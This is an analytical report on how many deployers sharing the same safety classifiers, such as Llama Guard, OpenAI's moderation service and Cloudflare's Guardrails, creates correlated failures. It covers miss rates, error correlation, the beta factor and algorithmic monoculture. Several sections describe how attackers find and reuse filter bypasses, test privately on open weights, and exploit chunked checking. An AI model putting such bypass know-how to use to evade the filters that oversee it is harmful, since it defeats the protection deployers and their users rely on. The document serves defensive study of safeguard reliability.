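# Shared safety classifiers as a single point of failure

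## What safety classifiers do and how deployers come to share them

A safety classifier, or filter, is a model or set of rules that judges whether an AI application should allow an input, output or action. Deployers, the organisations that put AI models into use for their own users or staff, place filters around chatbots, coding assistants and agents to block content such as requests for bomb-making instructions or answers that encourage self-harm. Instead of building its own filter, a deployer can download a guard model, which is a safety classifier published as model weights. It can also send its traffic to a moderation service, a classifier that a company hosts and deployers call over the network. A third option is to rely on the checks that the model's provider already runs on all customers.

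These shortcuts tend to lead many deployers to the same component. A single point of failure is a part whose failure can take down everything that depends on it. A popular filter could be one, because a harmful request that gets past it in one application may well get past it in the others. Sharing also has a benefit, since a repair to the filter can spread just as widely.

### The path of one request

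An application can have a filter at every stage. When a user types a message, an input filter classifies it before the language model receives it. If the message passes, the model writes an answer. An output filter then classifies the answer, usually in the context of the message that prompted it, and the application shows or withholds the answer. In an agent, where the model can also call tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, an action gate may also check a proposed action before the software carries it out.

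Liao's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* gives an example of the input check from Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects internet traffic. A user asks OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini how to steal company data without getting caught. Cloudflare's gateway runs the text through a filter, which returns "unsafe" for the non-violent crimes category. The customer has set that category to "block", so the gateway rejects the request, and OpenAI neither receives the prompt nor charges for any tokens. If the customer had set the category to "flag", the gateway would have logged the result and forwarded the prompt anyway.

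Deployers may check both inputs and outputs because each check has a different advantage. In the 2025 model card for its guard model *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta explains that an input filter catches unsafe prompts early, while an output filter gives the model a chance to answer them harmlessly, so that the application suppresses only unsafe answers. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced violations more than output filtering did, but it also raised the overall refusal rate more.

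Many applications stream answers, displaying the text as the model writes it, so a check on the finished answer comes too late to keep it off the screen. OpenAI returns moderation scores for a streamed response only once the response is complete. Anthropic uses classifiers that can stop a Claude model's answer partway through, as its *Handle streaming refusals* describes.

Filters built for text only partly cover an agent's actions. OpenAI's moderation checks the arguments an agent passes to a tool and the tool's output, when these appear in the conversation, but not tool names, descriptions or schemas. A deployer could run such a check before a tool call and use the result to decide whether to allow the call. It is less clear how much protection this gives, because the text of a command to delete a folder looks much the same whether the folder holds temporary files or the company's accounts.

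### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Many filters give each item a score, often between 0 and 1, and the deployer sets a threshold at which blocking starts. A message that scores 0.4 gets through at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.3. A miss is a harmful item that the filter allows, and a false alarm is a harmless item that it blocks or flags. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and no threshold eliminates both unless every harmful item scores higher than every harmless one.

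In Meta's in-house test on English text, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. The table applies those rates to 10,000 items and assumes, for illustration, that one in a hundred is unsafe.

| | Filter blocks | Filter allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 69 (caught) | 31 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,089 (false alarms) | 8,811 (correctly allowed) | 9,900 |

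The filter misses 31 of every 100 harmful items. Of the 1,158 items it blocks, only about one in seventeen is harmful, because harmless traffic is far more common. Ordinary messages are probably easier to classify than Meta's test items, in which case the real number of false alarms would be lower. False alarms are one reason deployers don't just lower the threshold until the filter catches everything harmful.

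A filter's miss rate also depends on the test. In the *Llama Guard 3 8B* model card, Meta reports that its previous text model caught 93% of unsafe English responses, with 4% false alarms. In the Llama Guard 4 card, Meta reports that the new model's recall (the share of harmful items caught) is 4 points higher than the old model's and its false alarm rate is 3 points lower, which puts Llama Guard 3 at roughly 65% and 14%. The same model therefore missed about 7% of harmful responses in one of Meta's in-house evaluations and about 35% in the other. The later evaluation gives each hazard category equal weight, which may explain part of the gap.

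Guard models do worse still on tests that lean towards deliberate attacks. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three other open guard models on 13 public datasets, several of them made up of jailbreaks or of prompt injections, which are texts written to hijack a model's instructions. Averaged over the datasets, the three models missed between 46% and 59% of the items they should have flagged, and wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of harmless ones.

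### How Llama Guard reaches a verdict

Llama Guard is a language model that Meta fine-tuned to judge whether messages in a conversation are safe (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023, *Llama Guard*). Its input has four parts: a numbered list of hazard categories with a description of what each allows and forbids, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the agent's, the conversation itself, and the required output format. The model writes either "safe" or "unsafe", and if unsafe, it lists the codes of the violated categories on the next line.

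In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and an agent recommends stealing one from a zoo. The model should return "safe" when instructed to classify the user's message, and "unsafe" with the code for criminal planning when instructed to classify the agent's reply. The same weights handle both tasks, and changing a few words of the instruction switches between them.

The score comes from the same process. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Since "safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, the probability that the first token is "unsafe" serves as the score, to which a deployer applies a threshold. Mozilla.ai offers a software wrapper for running Llama Guard 3 locally. According to its documentation page, *Llama Guard*, the wrapper rejects text if the generated answer contains the word "unsafe" and returns no score, so deployers who use it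 can't set a threshold.

The first version started from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Meta tuned it using a fairly small set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, holding back a quarter for evaluation. Meta's staff took the prompts from a public Anthropic dataset, had a Llama model write the responses, and asked the company's red team (people who attack systems to find weaknesses) to label them. In some training examples, they removed the violated category from the list of hazards and changed the correct answer to "safe". They wanted the model to apply the policy it was given instead of one learned in training, so that a deployer could drop or rewrite categories without retraining.

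Llama Guard 3, from 2024, covers eight languages and fourteen categories, coded S1 to S14. Thirteen follow a list from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks. S14 covers abuse of code interpreters, such as attempts to break out of the container in which an agent's code runs. Meta acknowledges three limits, which every copy of the model shares. Defamation, intellectual property and election claims can require up-to-date facts that the model lacks, its training data may limit its judgement, and crafted inputs may get around it.

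### Who controls a hosted filter

A moderation service does a similar job remotely, through a network call. OpenAI's is free and returns an overall flag, plus a true-or-false value and a score for each category. OpenAI advises deployers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block.

In practice, a hosted service gives the deployer less control than a guard model. A guard model's weights stay the same on the deployer's own disk until someone replaces them, and the deployer sets the threshold and keeps the logs, including the scores. With a hosted service, the host can change the model. OpenAI tells its customers that it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously and that policies built on the scores may need recalibrating over time. A threshold of 0.4 that worked well in spring could give different results in autumn, even if the deployer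 changed nothing. So far, upgrades seem less frequent than that warning implies. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), dated June 2026, still describes a snapshot from September 2024 as the service's model.

Deployers' logs also differ. Faulkner and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, point out that commercial filters often return only a decision, without a calibrated score, and that privacy guarantees can bar an operator's staff from reading the messages. The operator can then count how often the filter blocks messages but can't directly check whether its decisions were right. A blind spot could therefore persist at many deployers without any of them noticing.

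### Three degrees of sharing

Which failures deployers can have in common depends on how closely they share a filter. They share one most closely when they use the same hosted service. Everyone who requests the "latest" version from OpenAI's endpoint depends on OpenAI's choice of model, so they may all be affected by the same blind spots, updates, outages and repairs.

Other deployers run the same weights separately. They can download Llama Guard 3 8B from Hugging Face, the largest public hub for AI models. Microsoft lists the same weights in Azure's catalogue as *Llama Guard 3 8B*, and Cloudflare lists them as *llama-guard-3-8b*, which developers can call directly on its servers. An outage at one of these places leaves the others running. An update, good or bad, reaches only the deployers who install it, but every copy of the weights has the same blind spots.

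Setting different thresholds on the same classifier gives only limited protection against shared misses. Suppose one deployer blocks at 0.3 and another at 0.5, with the same category list. Every harmful message that scores below 0.3 gets past both. The stricter filter catches everything the laxer one does, plus some messages it lets through, so chaining the two would catch no more than the stricter one alone. Compressing the weights to save memory also changes little on average. Meta measured recall of 92.5% on English responses for its 8-bit version, against 93.1% for the original. Such close averages don't prove that both versions miss the same items, though it would be surprising if most of the misses differed. Rewriting the category descriptions or fine-tuning further could change more.

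The loosest kind of sharing is common lineage, where filters with different names and makers come from the same base model, training data, labels or hazard categories. NVIDIA tuned its guard model, *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025), from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative of the Llama 3.1 model beneath Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 4 has a different base, a cut-down Llama 4 Scout, but Meta trained it partly on Llama Guard 3's data and kept the same fourteen categories. Some of this convergence is deliberate. Meta adopted the MLCommons hazards hoping to encourage a common industry standard, since filters with different policies are very hard to compare. Common lineage is a reason to suspect that filters share errors, but confirming it requires measurement.

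### Filters that come with the model

A deployer can also share a filter without having chosen one, through provider-side classifiers, which a model's provider applies to its customers' traffic. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists six Claude models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose safety classifiers can decline a deployer's request. The deployer's software then receives a normal response with "refusal" as the reason for stopping and a label for the policy area. Anthropic says another Claude model will usually answer the same request, so the refusals evidently depend on which model a deployer calls.

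Microsoft applies default safety policies, including content filters, to every model in its Azure OpenAI service except Whisper, which transcribes speech. For models from its wider catalogue that customers use through a serverless interface, Microsoft by default applies its own moderation service, Azure AI Content Safety, and sets it to filter text rated medium severity or above for hate, self-harm, sexual content or violence. A customer on Azure who swaps one text model for another to diversify its safeguards may therefore still have the same content filter.

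A shared filter may contain several classifiers. Microsoft's *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio* describes an ensemble of classification models that handles both prompts and completions. An ensemble may have fewer blind spots than a single model, but it is still one service with one operator, and its customers share any blind spots that remain.

### One gate in front of many models

Agents can share a safety filter without sharing an underlying model. Two agents built on rival companies' models can use the same filter, while two copies of the same agent can use different ones. When agents with different models share a filter, a blind spot in it exposes both, but whether harm results also depends on how each model handles the request, since one may refuse what the other carries out.

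Cloudflare's AI Gateway is a clear example because Cloudflare publishes which models its filter uses. The gateway is a proxy between an application and its model providers, which can include OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Liao presents the filtering feature, called Guardrails, as a uniform layer for deployers that use several providers, since providers build different safeguards into their models. Customers turn it on in the settings with a few clicks. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, Guardrails currently uses Llama Guard 3 8B for the content categories and Prompt Guard 2 86M, a much smaller model, for prompt injection. A customer who turns on both checks therefore shares both models with every other customer who has done the same, and could easily be unaware of it.

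Customers can set each category to flag, ignore or block, separately for prompts and responses. Cloudflare decides the rest, and it reserves the option of updating the underlying model. It runs categories S1 to S13 but leaves out S14, the code-interpreter category, which an agent's deployer might have wanted most. It also splits long texts into chunks and has the filter evaluate each chunk separately, which presumably makes it harder to catch a request that is harmful only when its parts are read together. Any such weakness would be shared by Cloudflare's customers, but not by people who run the same weights themselves on the full text.

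Guardrails checks the prompt of a streamed request, but its handling of the response depends on which of Cloudflare's two interfaces the customer uses. On one, it evaluates the response and logs the result but does not enforce it, so the user receives text that the customer had set Guardrails to block. On the other, the gateway holds the response until the check is complete and then delivers it all at once.

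When the filter doesn't respond, what happens to a request depends on the customer's settings. If the customer has set at least one category to "block", the gateway stops the request, which engineers call failing closed. If the customer has set categories only to "flag", the request goes ahead unchecked, which is called failing open. A single fault in the service behind Guardrails could therefore halt some applications and leave others unfiltered at the same time.

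Meta recommends deploying Llama Guard 3 alongside Llama 3.1 and includes it by default in its reference implementations, the sample systems that developers copy from. A deployer who follows that advice and then adds Cloudflare's gateway as a second layer runs the same guard model twice. The second pass might catch a little extra because of the chunking or a different category list, but it is far from an independent check.

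### What the adoption figures measure

Public download counts give only a rough indication of how many deployers depend on the same few filters. Hugging Face displayed 61,673 downloads of Llama Guard 3 8B and 154,991 of Llama Guard 4 12B for the month to early June 2026. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that every request for a designated file, normally a small configuration file, counts as one download, even if the request is only for the file's header. An automated test that fetches the model again each night therefore adds thirty downloads a month, although it protects no users.

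The download count can also be far too low. A host such as Cloudflare could fetch the weights once and serve any number of customers from that copy. Hugging Face lists five fine-tuned and fifteen compressed variants of Llama Guard 3 8B as separate models. It also links the model to 42 small hosted applications, called "Spaces", but several of those visible at the top of the list are tools for compressing models or a benchmark for guard models, not products with users to protect.

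Run counts have a different flaw, since they don't show how many users the runs came from. Replicate, which rents out models by the call, listed 76,900 runs of *llama-guard-4-12b* around the same date. Nearly all of them could have come from one busy application, or from hundreds of developers trying it out.

Cloud defaults probably matter more than either number, because a default covers customers who never think about filtering. But Microsoft lets customers configure the filters on some kinds of deployment, and its statements about defaults don't include the share of customers who keep them. Liao says MLCommons also uses Llama Guard to evaluate the safety of foundation models, and download counts can't distinguish this use from others. If the same guard model both screens an application and evaluates the underlying model, the evaluation could miss the same harmful content that the screen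 lets through.

We found no count of how many deployers use each filter. Compiling one would require figures held mostly by the hosts, such as how many Cloudflare customers have turned on Guardrails, how many Azure deployments still use the default configuration, and how much traffic goes through each.

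## How sharing changes the odds of joint failure

A simple probability model can show how sharing affects the odds of joint failure. Suppose that 100 deployers all receive the same harmful message, and that each one's filter has a 1% chance of missing it. In the shared case, all of them call one hosted filter, so either they all miss the message or none do. In the independent case, each deployer has its own filter, and a miss at one doesn't change the odds of a miss at the others.

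The expected number of misses per message is the same in both cases (100 × 1% = 1), but the shared filter's misses cluster. It produces no misses for 99 messages out of 100 and 100 misses for the remaining one. Independent filters usually produce zero, one or two misses per message. The table shows the chance that at least a given number of deployers miss the message.

| Deployers that miss the message | Shared filter | Independent filters |
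|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 1% | 63% |
| at least 2 | 1% | 26% |
| at least 3 | 1% | 7.9% |
| at least 4 | 1% | 1.8% |
| at least 5 | 1% | 0.34% |
| at least 10 | 1% | about 1 in 13 million |
| all 100 | 1% | 1 in 10^200 |

The 63% comes from the chance that every independent filter catches the message, which is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%.

### One failure or many

Whether sharing makes things worse depends on how many deployers have to fail to cause harm. Sometimes one is enough, as when a person wants instructions for making a poison. That person needs only one chatbot to answer, and a second copy of the answer adds little. Independent filters are much worse in this case, because they give the person a 63% chance of getting an answer, compared with 1% under a shared filter.

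Other harms need many failures at about the same time. A malicious instruction that spreads from one company's agents to the next will die out if most of them stop it, and a fraud campaign may not be profitable unless it gets through on many platforms. Sharing a classifier is far worse for these harms. In the example, sharing is more dangerous if the harm needs five or more deployers to fail, and safer otherwise.

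If each miss does the same fixed amount of damage, sharing a classifier doesn't change the expected damage. A single deployer then has no reason to care whether its classifier is shared, since its own risk is 1% either way. An insurer that covers all 100 deployers probably would care, because it could face 100 claims on the same day.

Sharing also protects less well against people who try more than once. Someone who sends 100 different messages to the shared filter, each with its own 1% chance of passing, is as likely to get one through as someone who sends one message to 100 independent filters. The message that passes then works at every deployer using the shared filter.

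The same reasoning applies inside a single application that runs several filters in a row. Yang (2026) points out in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* that such a stack misses a harmful item only if every layer misses it, but raises a false alarm if any layer does. Two independent filters that each miss 10% of harmful items and flag 5% of harmless ones would together miss 1% and flag almost 10%. Two copies of the same filter would still miss 10% and flag 5%. So adding a more independent layer usually catches more harmful items but also raises more false alarms.

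### Between shared and independent

Most real filters fall somewhere between these two cases. Let N be the number of deployers, p the miss rate of each filter, and ρ (rho) the error correlation between any two filters, where 0 means no association and 1 means identical errors. The variance of the number of misses, which measures how widely that number swings around its average, is

N p(1 − p) [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

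The part before the bracket is the variance for independent filters. The bracket adds the effect of every pair of filters that tend to miss the same things. In the example, ρ = 0 gives a variance of 0.99, so the number of misses typically differs from its average by about 1. With ρ = 1, the variance is 99 and the typical difference is about 10.

Even a weak correlation matters in a large group. With 100 deployers, a correlation of 0.01 nearly doubles the variance. Actual correlations can be much higher. Yang found a median of 0.43 between pairs of language models judging agents' actions, using the stricter of two ways of counting misses. With that correlation, the variance in the example would be about 43.

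The joint miss rate of two filters (the share of harmful items that both allow) can be calculated exactly from their individual miss rates and the correlation between their misses. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives the formula, which reduces to p² + ρp(1 − p) when both filters have miss rate p and the correlation is ρ. Two independent filters with 1% miss rates would both miss 0.01% of harmful items. With a correlation of 0.43, they would both miss 0.44%, or 44 times as much. Multiplying the miss rates would therefore badly overstate the protection, though the second filter would still catch more than half of what the first missed.

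Two filters can also have only a moderate correlation when one misses everything the other misses. Suppose two deployers set different thresholds on the same classifier, so that one misses 1% of harmful items and the other misses the same 1% plus a further 4%. The correlation between their misses is only 0.44, because two filters with different miss rates can't reach a correlation of 1.

### The beta factor

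Reliability engineers face a similar problem with redundant equipment, such as the backup systems in a nuclear power plant. A backup is of little use if one flood disables both it and the main system. When one cause makes several supposedly separate components fail together, engineers call it a common-cause failure. They often summarise the risk with the beta factor (β), the fraction of a component's failures whose cause also affects all the others. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 suggests this approach.

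Suppose β is 10% for the 100 deployers, and each filter's total miss rate is still about 1%. One harmful message in 1,000 then gets past everyone. For the other messages, each filter independently has a 0.9% chance of a miss. Compared with full sharing, the chance that all the deployers miss a message drops from 1% to 0.1%, but the chance that at least one does rises from 1% to about 60%. Partial sharing can thus make it likely that someone fails while still leaving a noticeable chance that everyone does.

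The model suits an outage or a bad update at a hosted service, which can hit all customers at once. It suits blind spots less well because it assumes that a common cause always affects the whole group, while a cleverly worded message might get past 60 filters and not the other 40. The average correlation between deployers is also, on its own, a poor guide to the chance of total failure. Suppose that ten suppliers each serve ten of the deployers, and that the suppliers' filters are independent. The average correlation between two deployers is then 0.09, and the variance is nearly the same as with a beta factor of 10%. But all 100 deployers fail only if all ten suppliers' filters miss the same message, which has a chance of 1 in 10^20, compared with 1 in 1,000 with the beta factor.

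### Why separately built filters fail together

Having separate teams build safety filters may not make the filters fail independently. Aerospace engineers proposed a similar approach for flight-control software, in which several teams would write the same program and a majority vote among the versions would decide each output. They expected different teams to make different mistakes. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA report, showed why this expectation is usually wrong, even if the teams never speak to each other.

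Their model gives each input a difficulty: the proportion of all the programmers who might have done the job whose program would get that input wrong. Carried over to filters, it is the proportion of possible filters that would miss a given harmful message. If a message has a difficulty of 60%, two filters drawn at random from that population will both miss it with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. To get the joint miss rate over all messages, one averages these squared difficulties. The average of a set of squares always equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

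joint miss rate = (mean miss rate)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the value that independence would give. The second can't be negative, and it is zero only if every message is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. The increase comes from the coins sharing the same condition on each toss, even though neither influences the other.

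With filters, the effect can be much larger than one percentage point. Suppose 90% of harmful messages each have a 1% chance of getting past a filter, and the other 10% each have a 60% chance, perhaps because they are in a rare language or use unfamiliar slang.

- The mean miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%.
- Under independence, two filters would both miss 6.9% × 6.9% = 0.48% of messages.
- The actual joint miss rate is 0.9 × (1%)² + 0.1 × (60%)² = 3.6%, more than seven times as high.

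A second filter with a 6.9% miss rate catches only about 48% of the messages that get past the first, compared with 93% if the two filters' misses were independent. Most of the messages that the first filter misses are hard ones, which the second is also likely to miss. A third filter would do no better, since it would still miss 60% of the hard messages that got past the other two.

Eckhardt and Lee found the same diminishing returns for software. In one of their illustrations, a single program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000, and the designers want a majority vote that fails less than once in a billion. If failures were independent, five programs would be enough. When some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen. Eckhardt and Lee had little data on real programs, so they made up the spread of difficulties. The example therefore shows how large an error the independence assumption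 could cause, not how large an error it usually causes.

If each of the 100 deployers has a separately built filter from the population above, a hard message gets past about 60 of them. One harmful message in ten is hard, so the chance that at least half of the deployers miss a random harmful message is almost 10%. If they all used a single filter from the same population, the chance would be only 6.9%. Building the filters separately makes it practically impossible for all 100 to fail together, but it makes a failure of at least half of them more likely.

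This reversal requires some messages to defeat more than half of the filters. If the hard messages had a miss rate of 40% instead of 60%, at least half of the separate filters would fail only about 0.3% of the time, compared with 4.9% for a shared filter. Eckhardt and Lee describe a similar reversal in majority voting, where adding programs makes failure more likely on any input that most programmers get wrong. They thought their most extreme example, with 60% of programmers in error, was perhaps highly unlikely. It seems less unlikely for guard models, because the three Faulkner and colleagues tested missed around half of the items they should have flagged.

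### How far the model carries over to filters

Eckhardt and Lee's result is an average over all the pairs of programs that independent teams might produce. A particular pair can do better, and might by luck fail on entirely different inputs. But there is some evidence that the problem occurs in practice. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 independently written programs and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

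The model could well underestimate how often filters fail together. It assumes that each developer draws independently from the population of possible filters. Developers who start from the same base model or training data don't do that, so their filters may share mistakes beyond those caused by difficult inputs. Ghanem makes this argument about AI systems that write software and AI systems that check it, because two organisations can be separate on paper and still license the same model.

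Testing could add to the overlap. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the possibility that debugging makes each version more reliable but the versions less diverse. In the filter example, suppose every developer runs the same public benchmark and fixes all the easy misses, cutting the miss rate on 90% of messages from 1% to zero. The average miss rate falls from 6.9% to 6%, but the joint miss rate stays at 3.6% because nearly all of it came from the hard messages. The correlation between filters rises from 0.49 to 0.57, and a second filter now catches a smaller share of the messages the first one misses.

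In theory, two filters can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Ghanem writes the joint failure rate of two different systems as the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of their difficulties, which measures whether the same inputs tend to be hard for both. The covariance can be negative if the systems work differently enough. Suppose a tenth of harmful messages are hard for one filter, a different tenth are hard for the other, and the miss rates are otherwise as before. Both filters would miss only 0.13% of messages, compared with 0.48% under independence. Ghanem credits Littlewood and Miller with showing that deliberately different methods can produce this result. Different messages must be hard for each filter, and a different name or supplier doesn't guarantee that.

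### An attacker who pays once

An attacker chooses messages, rather than sending them at random as assumed so far, and can keep searching until one works. A filter that misses 1% of random harmful messages therefore won't necessarily stop 99% of attackers. More useful measures are how hard a bypass is to find and how often the attacker can use it.

Suppose an attacker must spend $10,000 in time and computing to find a message that defeats a filter, can send it for almost nothing, and gains $500 from each deployer whose filter it gets past. If 100 deployers have separate filters, each with a different weakness, no attack is worthwhile, because the attacker would spend $10,000 to gain $500. If they share a filter, the attacker spends $10,000 once and gains $50,000. Sharing therefore lowers the break-even gain per deployer from $10,000 to $100. This matters most for small deployers, which might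 otherwise be protected because attackers could gain so little from them.

Separate filters help an attacker who needs only one success, because the attacker can choose the weakest. Suppose that the cost of defeating a filter is spread evenly between $1,000 and $20,000. With 100 separate filters, an attacker who knows which is weakest will pay about $1,200 on average. Defeating a single shared filter drawn at random from the same range would cost $10,500 on average. Separate filters still deter attacks that are worthwhile only if they succeed against many deployers, so the contrast between needing one failure and needing many applies to deliberate attacks as well as chance failures.

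In practice, one bypass might work on some filters and not on others. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish between defeating two defences with separate prompts and defeating both with the same prompt. An attacker who tailors a new prompt to each defence may be able to get the same harmful request past both, even though neither prompt works on the other defence. The attacker then has to do the work twice, and reuse saves effort only if a single prompt defeats both. Attacking each filter separately doesn't test whether one prompt would work on both. Neither result predicts how well an attack on both filters in sequence would do, because a prompt then has to get past both at once.

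*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that comes close to counting how many times an attacker must develop a new attack. It is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together defeat a chosen share of a group of models, divided by the size of the group. The measure would be 1/100 for 100 deployers with the same filter, and 1 if each deployer needed its own attack. In a test on eight language models from five developers, defeating all eight took an estimated 5.4 attacks on average. That fell to 4.1 after the researchers trained every model on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. The test measured how language models answered harmful requests, not how filters performed, so the numbers can't be applied directly to guard models.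 But it suggests that common training material can make attacks easier to reuse, even when the models come from different companies.

Ghanem also lists transferable attacks among the effects of common model lineage. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) includes a test of an attacker who tries to cause false alarms on harmless inputs, but it does not establish that such attacks generally succeed. If someone found a reliable way to trigger false alarms in a shared filter, that one discovery could disrupt every deployer who blocks whatever the filter flags.

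### Open weights and logged services

How hard it is to find a bypass also depends on whether anyone can see the attacker's attempts. If a guard model's weights are public, an attacker can run a private copy and test as many messages as computing power allows, and deployers see nothing until the attacker has one that works. With a hosted service, the host receives the failed attempts too, and can limit how many an account makes or close the account. If the host keeps logs and reviews them, finding a bypass should therefore take more effort and carry some risk of discovery.

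Each time an attacker uses a bypass, they risk detection. Suppose the filter's host has a 5% chance of noticing each successful use and repairs the filter immediately. An attacker working through the 100 deployers could then expect about 20 uses before the bypass stopped working everywhere. At $500 each, those uses would bring in just under $10,000, slightly less than the cost of the bypass. The attack would therefore be unprofitable even though all 100 deployers share the filter, but a slightly slower repair or a slightly lower chance of detection would make it profitable again.

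Deployers who run their own copies of an open model don't get this protection automatically. If one of them notices the bypass, the others have to hear about it, and each deployer has to install a fix once someone has made one. The bypass keeps working on every copy that hasn't been updated. But public weights also help defenders, because independent researchers can search for weaknesses without the host's permission, and a deployer can retrain its copy in ways that may break a known bypass.

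By this reasoning, an attacker who finds a way past a hosted filter can use it against many deployers, but possibly not for long. If the same number of deployers use an unmodified open model, the attacker can reach about as many of them, search for a bypass in private, and use it for longer. This is inferred from the model, not measured, and it assumes that the host examines its traffic. A logged service could lose most of its advantage if privacy guarantees prevent staff from reading messages or if nobody investigates the alerts.

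## The dispute over many decision-makers using one algorithm

The examples so far mostly assumed that every filter was equally accurate. In practice, the shared filter may be more accurate than any that a single deployer could build, because its maker can spread the cost over many users. Whether everyone should then adopt it is part of a wider dispute about algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Most of that dispute is about hiring, and not all of it applies to filters.

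### A better algorithm that leaves the group worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that two firms can each have good reason to adopt a more accurate algorithm, yet make worse hires overall when both use it. In an example simpler than their model, two firms each want to hire one of three candidates, worth 10, 1 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list. Each list either ranks the candidates correctly or puts the best one last. Each firm's own recruiters make this mistake 20% of the time, independently of the other firm's. A vendor's algorithm makes it only 10% of the time, but gives both firms the same list.

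The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

| | Other firm uses its recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiters | 5.30 | 4.95 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 5.85 | 5.00 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both choose it, each averages 5.00, compared with 5.30 if both keep their recruiters. With recruiters, the best candidate goes unhired only if both firms make the mistake, which happens 4% of the time, compared with 10% with the shared algorithm. An algorithm that made the mistake less than 4% of the time would also be better for the two firms as a group.

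Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that however accurately recruiters rank candidates, some more accurate algorithm will produce the trap. The proof covers any model of ranking errors that meets two conditions. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking.

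The losses in their examples are small. In one example with three candidates, the total value of the hires is about 4% lower when both firms use the algorithm. In another, with three firms, each firm's average falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. Some standard models of ranking don't meet the conditions, and in one case with 15 candidates, a firm does better by using its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one. So the result shows that the trap is possible, but not that it is common or causes large losses.

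One assumption fits moderation well, because deployers who call the same filter with the same settings get the same verdict. The assumption that the alternatives err independently is more doubtful, since separately built filters tend to make mistakes on the same messages. If the two firms' recruiters made mistakes with a correlation of 0.43, the median Yang found between models judging agents' actions, both would overlook the best candidate 10.9% of the time, and the shared algorithm would do slightly better.

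The assumption that firms compete for the same candidates does not apply to safety classifiers at all. A firm that hires someone removes that person from the pool, which is why the second firm benefits from a different list. A deployer that allows a message takes nothing away from other deployers. If each deployer's losses depend only on its own mistakes, one shared filter that misses 10% of harmful messages is better for the group than separate filters that each miss 20%.

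A similar trap can still arise when a harm requires several deployers to fail. Two independent filters that each miss 20% of harmful messages would both miss only 4%, while a more accurate shared filter that misses 10% would fail both deployers on that same 10%. Deployers who bear the harm from their own misses, but not harm that spreads between companies, would choose the shared filter anyway.

### Whether the same people lose everywhere

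Kleinberg and Raghavan count the losses to firms, while *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) examines whether every decision-maker fails the same people. The paper also extends the idea of monoculture to systems that only share components. Its component-sharing hypothesis predicts that systems with the same training data or base model will fail the same people more often.

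The score is the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if failures were independent. If two systems each fail 10% of people, independence predicts that both will fail 1%. If both actually fail 3%, the score is 3. The earlier example of filters with a 6.9% miss rate, most of it from a few hard messages, would score about 7.6. A lower score doesn't always mean that two filters are more different, because the scale depends on the failure rate. Two identical systems score 10 if they fail 10% of people but only 2 if they fail half.

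To test the effect of sharing training data, Bommasani and colleagues trained simple classifiers on public datasets, including German credit contracts and US census records. They trained three models on the census records to predict whether a person had a job, whether they had health insurance, and how their income compared with the poverty line. The three models learned either from the same people or from different random samples of the same population. The researchers counted any wrong prediction as a "failure", whether or not it hurt the person.

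Models trained on the same people generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on different people did. Error rates in the two conditions were almost identical, so ordinary accuracy figures would not have revealed the difference. The pattern didn't appear in every comparison, and the difference shrank as the samples grew.

The overlap was also greater for individuals than for racial groups, whose scores in the census data stayed close to 1, the value expected under independence. An audit of a filter's false alarms could likewise find similar averages for every dialect or nationality and still miss people whose way of writing sets off every filter.

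The results for shared base models were less consistent. Bommasani and colleagues built classifiers to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some started from CLIP, a large pretrained image model, and others were trained from scratch on the celebrity photographs alone. The hypothesis predicted that errors would overlap more among the classifiers built on CLIP, but they overlapped most among those trained from scratch. The researchers suspect that the classifiers trained from scratch picked up quirks of the small photograph collection, which CLIP's much broader training helped the others avoid.

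Putting a simple classifier on top of an unchanged base model led to more overlap than fine-tuning, which adjusts the base model's weights. The same was true of text classifiers built on the language model RoBERTa, although the researchers could compare those only by group because the texts came from different people.

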